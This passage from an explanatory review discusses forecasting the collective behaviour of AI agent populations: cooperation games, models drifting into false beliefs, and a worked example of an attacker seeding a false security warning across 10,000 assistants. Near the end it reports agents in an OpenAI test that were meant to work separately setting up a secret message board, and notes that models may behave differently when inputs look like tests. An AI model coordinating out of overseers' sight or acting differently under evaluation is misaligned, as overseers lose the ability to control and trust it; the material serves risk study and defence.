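- In the common resource game, players harvest from a stock that regrows. If everyone shows restraint, it recovers fully each round. If everyone takes the larger amount in the first round, nothing is left and it never recovers.

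The researchers then simulated 512 users who could copy each other's choice of model and instruction, and were more likely to copy users who had earned more. The results after 2,000 generations are below. Welfare is the group's total payoff, on a scale from the worst possible (0%) to the best (100%).

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
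|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups did better because some consisted entirely of Collective agents, whose success others copied. If half of all users are Collective, a random group of four has a 1 in 16 chance of being entirely Collective, but a group of 64 has almost none.

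The payoffs also explain part of the difference. Contributions are doubled and split equally whatever the group's size, so a player who contributes one unit gets half a unit back in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. A contributor therefore loses almost twice as much in the larger group. A forecaster could have worked out this change in incentives on paper, but not how the models would respond to it.

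Tests on small groups would have missed some failures. In the common resource game, Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four whatever the mix of instructions. With 64 agents, even a group of only Collective strategies reached just 50% welfare. The strategies in these experiments could not communicate, and Willis and colleagues present the results as signs of risk rather than precise predictions.

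### Populations that talk themselves into false beliefs

False claims can take hold without an attacker. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured how eight open-weight models with up to 9 billion parameters change their confidence in a claim after hearing a peer's view. The tests covered 45 claims, including well-known falsehoods, and varied the model's prior confidence (seven levels), the peer's confidence (seven levels) and the wording of the message (four versions). Dhayalkar turned these measurements into a function, compared its predictions with the behavior of groups of 12 real agents, and used it to simulate 10,000 agents for 30 rounds.

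Populations based on four of the eight models came to believe false claims. Network connectivity explained almost none of the variation in average confidence. Even when 10% of agents never changed their minds, average confidence moved by at most 15 percentage points.

This finding and that of Passaro and colleagues seem to conflict because the two studies address different questions. In the naming game, either word can become dominant and then reinforce itself, so local clusters affect the outcome. In Dhayalkar's simulations, most models have a drift that pushes confidence in the same direction everywhere, so the network probably has little effect.

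Dhayalkar recommends checking a model's drift on known false claims before using it in a group, but the average drift alone would not be enough. On average, an exchange between two agents lowered their confidence in false claims by 2.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.5 points for Gemma-3-4B. Both models would have passed a check based on that average, yet 83% of the simulated runs with Qwen and 88% of those with Gemma ended with the population believing the false claim. One likely reason is that the average counts every combination of opinions equally, while a population spends most of its time in only a few of them. The simulations covered only four claims.

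### Will a false warning reach 500 assistants?

Suppose a company runs 10,000 assistants, each of which exchanges messages with eight others in a random network. An attacker makes ten of them send a false security warning. The company wants to know whether at least 500 assistants will end up sending it.

The company starts by measuring one assistant's response, using the method of Baumann and Starnini. The prompt contains the warning and states how many of the assistant's eight contacts have sent it. The company asks 200 times for each number from one to eight, which takes 1,600 queries. In use, an assistant decides again each time another contact sends the warning, so the chances accumulate. The results might be:

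| Contacts who have sent the warning | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of forwarding it when asked | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Chance of having forwarded it by then | 5% | 24% | 62% | 92% | over 99% |

With only ten initial senders, hardly anyone receives the warning from two contacts. Each initial sender reaches eight assistants and so causes 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 new senders on average. Each new sender has seven other contacts and causes another 0.35. The expected total is

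10 × [1 + 0.4 × (1 + 0.35 + 0.35² + …)] = 10 × (1 + 0.4/0.65) ≈ 16.

A few senders can start a large cascade only if an assistant's chance of forwarding the warning after hearing it from one contact exceeds 1/7, or about 14%. With more initial senders, assistants begin to hear the warning from several contacts, and their chances of forwarding it accumulate. With these accumulated chances, the mean-field equation for cascades gives a tipping point of about 380 initial senders, beyond which nearly all 10,000 assistants forward the warning.

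The 5% figure comes from only ten positive answers out of 200, so the true rate could be as high as about 9%, which would make the expected total about 30. With that average, the chance of 500 or more senders cannot exceed 30/500, or 6%, because otherwise those cases alone would push the average above 30. The real chance is probably much smaller.

Next, the company checks the calculation on 500 real assistants. If ten of them send the warning at first, about 20 should have sent it by the end. If 40 send it at first, nearly all 500 should end up sending it. A large discrepancy would mean that the assistants respond to something the measurement left out.

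The company can guarantee a limit on the number of senders, however the assistants respond, by deleting any message that has travelled two links. The ten initial senders have at most 80 contacts between them, and only those contacts could pass the warning on, so there can be at most 90 senders. The guarantee fails if assistants copy the warning into new messages.

Simulating the attack once would take only about 120 decisions if the warning died out, but it would not reveal the tipping point.

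The forecast would no longer apply if the attacker reworded the warning so that a single contact persuaded more than 14% of assistants. It would also no longer apply if one of the compromised assistants had 1,000 contacts instead of eight, because that assistant would cause about 50 new senders by itself. The same is true if the company switched to a different language model or gave its assistants a memory of earlier warnings.

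### Easier and harder than forecasting people

An agent without memory is easy to question repeatedly under fixed conditions. Baumann and Starnini point out that it also responds to a given prompt the same way in a measurement as in a population, whereas people may behave differently in a laboratory. However, a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test, and then even a very large number of queries would measure the wrong response.

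Unlike people, agents can also all change overnight, when a company updates their model. Durupinar (2026), in *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents*, simulated small crowds of agents that could see and hear one another's reactions. Alarm spread outwards from the first alarmed agents until the share of alarmed agents levelled off. But the four language models Durupinar tested differed in how strongly an agent's assigned personality affected its reactions, and this influenced whether alarm spread at all.

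Memory greatly increases the number of measurements needed. In the two-letter game, an agent that remembers both players' choices in five interactions can have 4⁵ = 1,024 different full memories. With 20 interactions, the number is about a trillion. Agents that learn during use are a further problem, as they are for any fitted rule.

Forecasters may also not know which agents are in contact with each other. OpenAI intended the agents in its test to have no contact with one another, so a forecast based on that plan would have ruled out any cascade. An adversary who knows the network better than the forecaster can target its hubs.

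Rare behaviour is hard to measure in both people and agents, but it matters more in large populations of agents because they make so many decisions. If 3,000 queries produce no harmful answer, the true rate could still be about one in 1,000. At that rate, 10,000 agents making 100 decisions each per day would make about 1,000 harmful ones.

### Unforeseeable harms or compact laws

The argument that nobody can foresee such harms is partly theoretical. Hammond and colleagues cite research in which chaos becomes the norm as the number of learning agents grows, and they warn that small changes can abruptly alter a whole system's behaviour. As of early 2025, they knew of no such chaos in the most advanced AI systems. They also call for simulations that could predict the behaviour of agent networks, so they do not consider forecasting hopeless.

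El and colleagues are more optimistic and think that the collective behaviour of AI agents follows compact laws. Baumann and Starnini's cascades support this view for agents that respond only to what the forecaster has measured. The bias that Flint Ashery and colleagues found also seems easier to explain once someone has measured how agents respond to different histories.

All these successes involve agents that choose from a short list of options, such as two letters or whether to share a post. The agents in OpenAI's test set up a secret message board and developed their own management rules, which no table of responses to a message would have predicted because nobody had listed those options. A limit on what agents can do, such as deleting messages after two links, covers behaviour that nobody has thought of, but only while the limit holds. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be working separately,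 but they communicated through the message board anyway.
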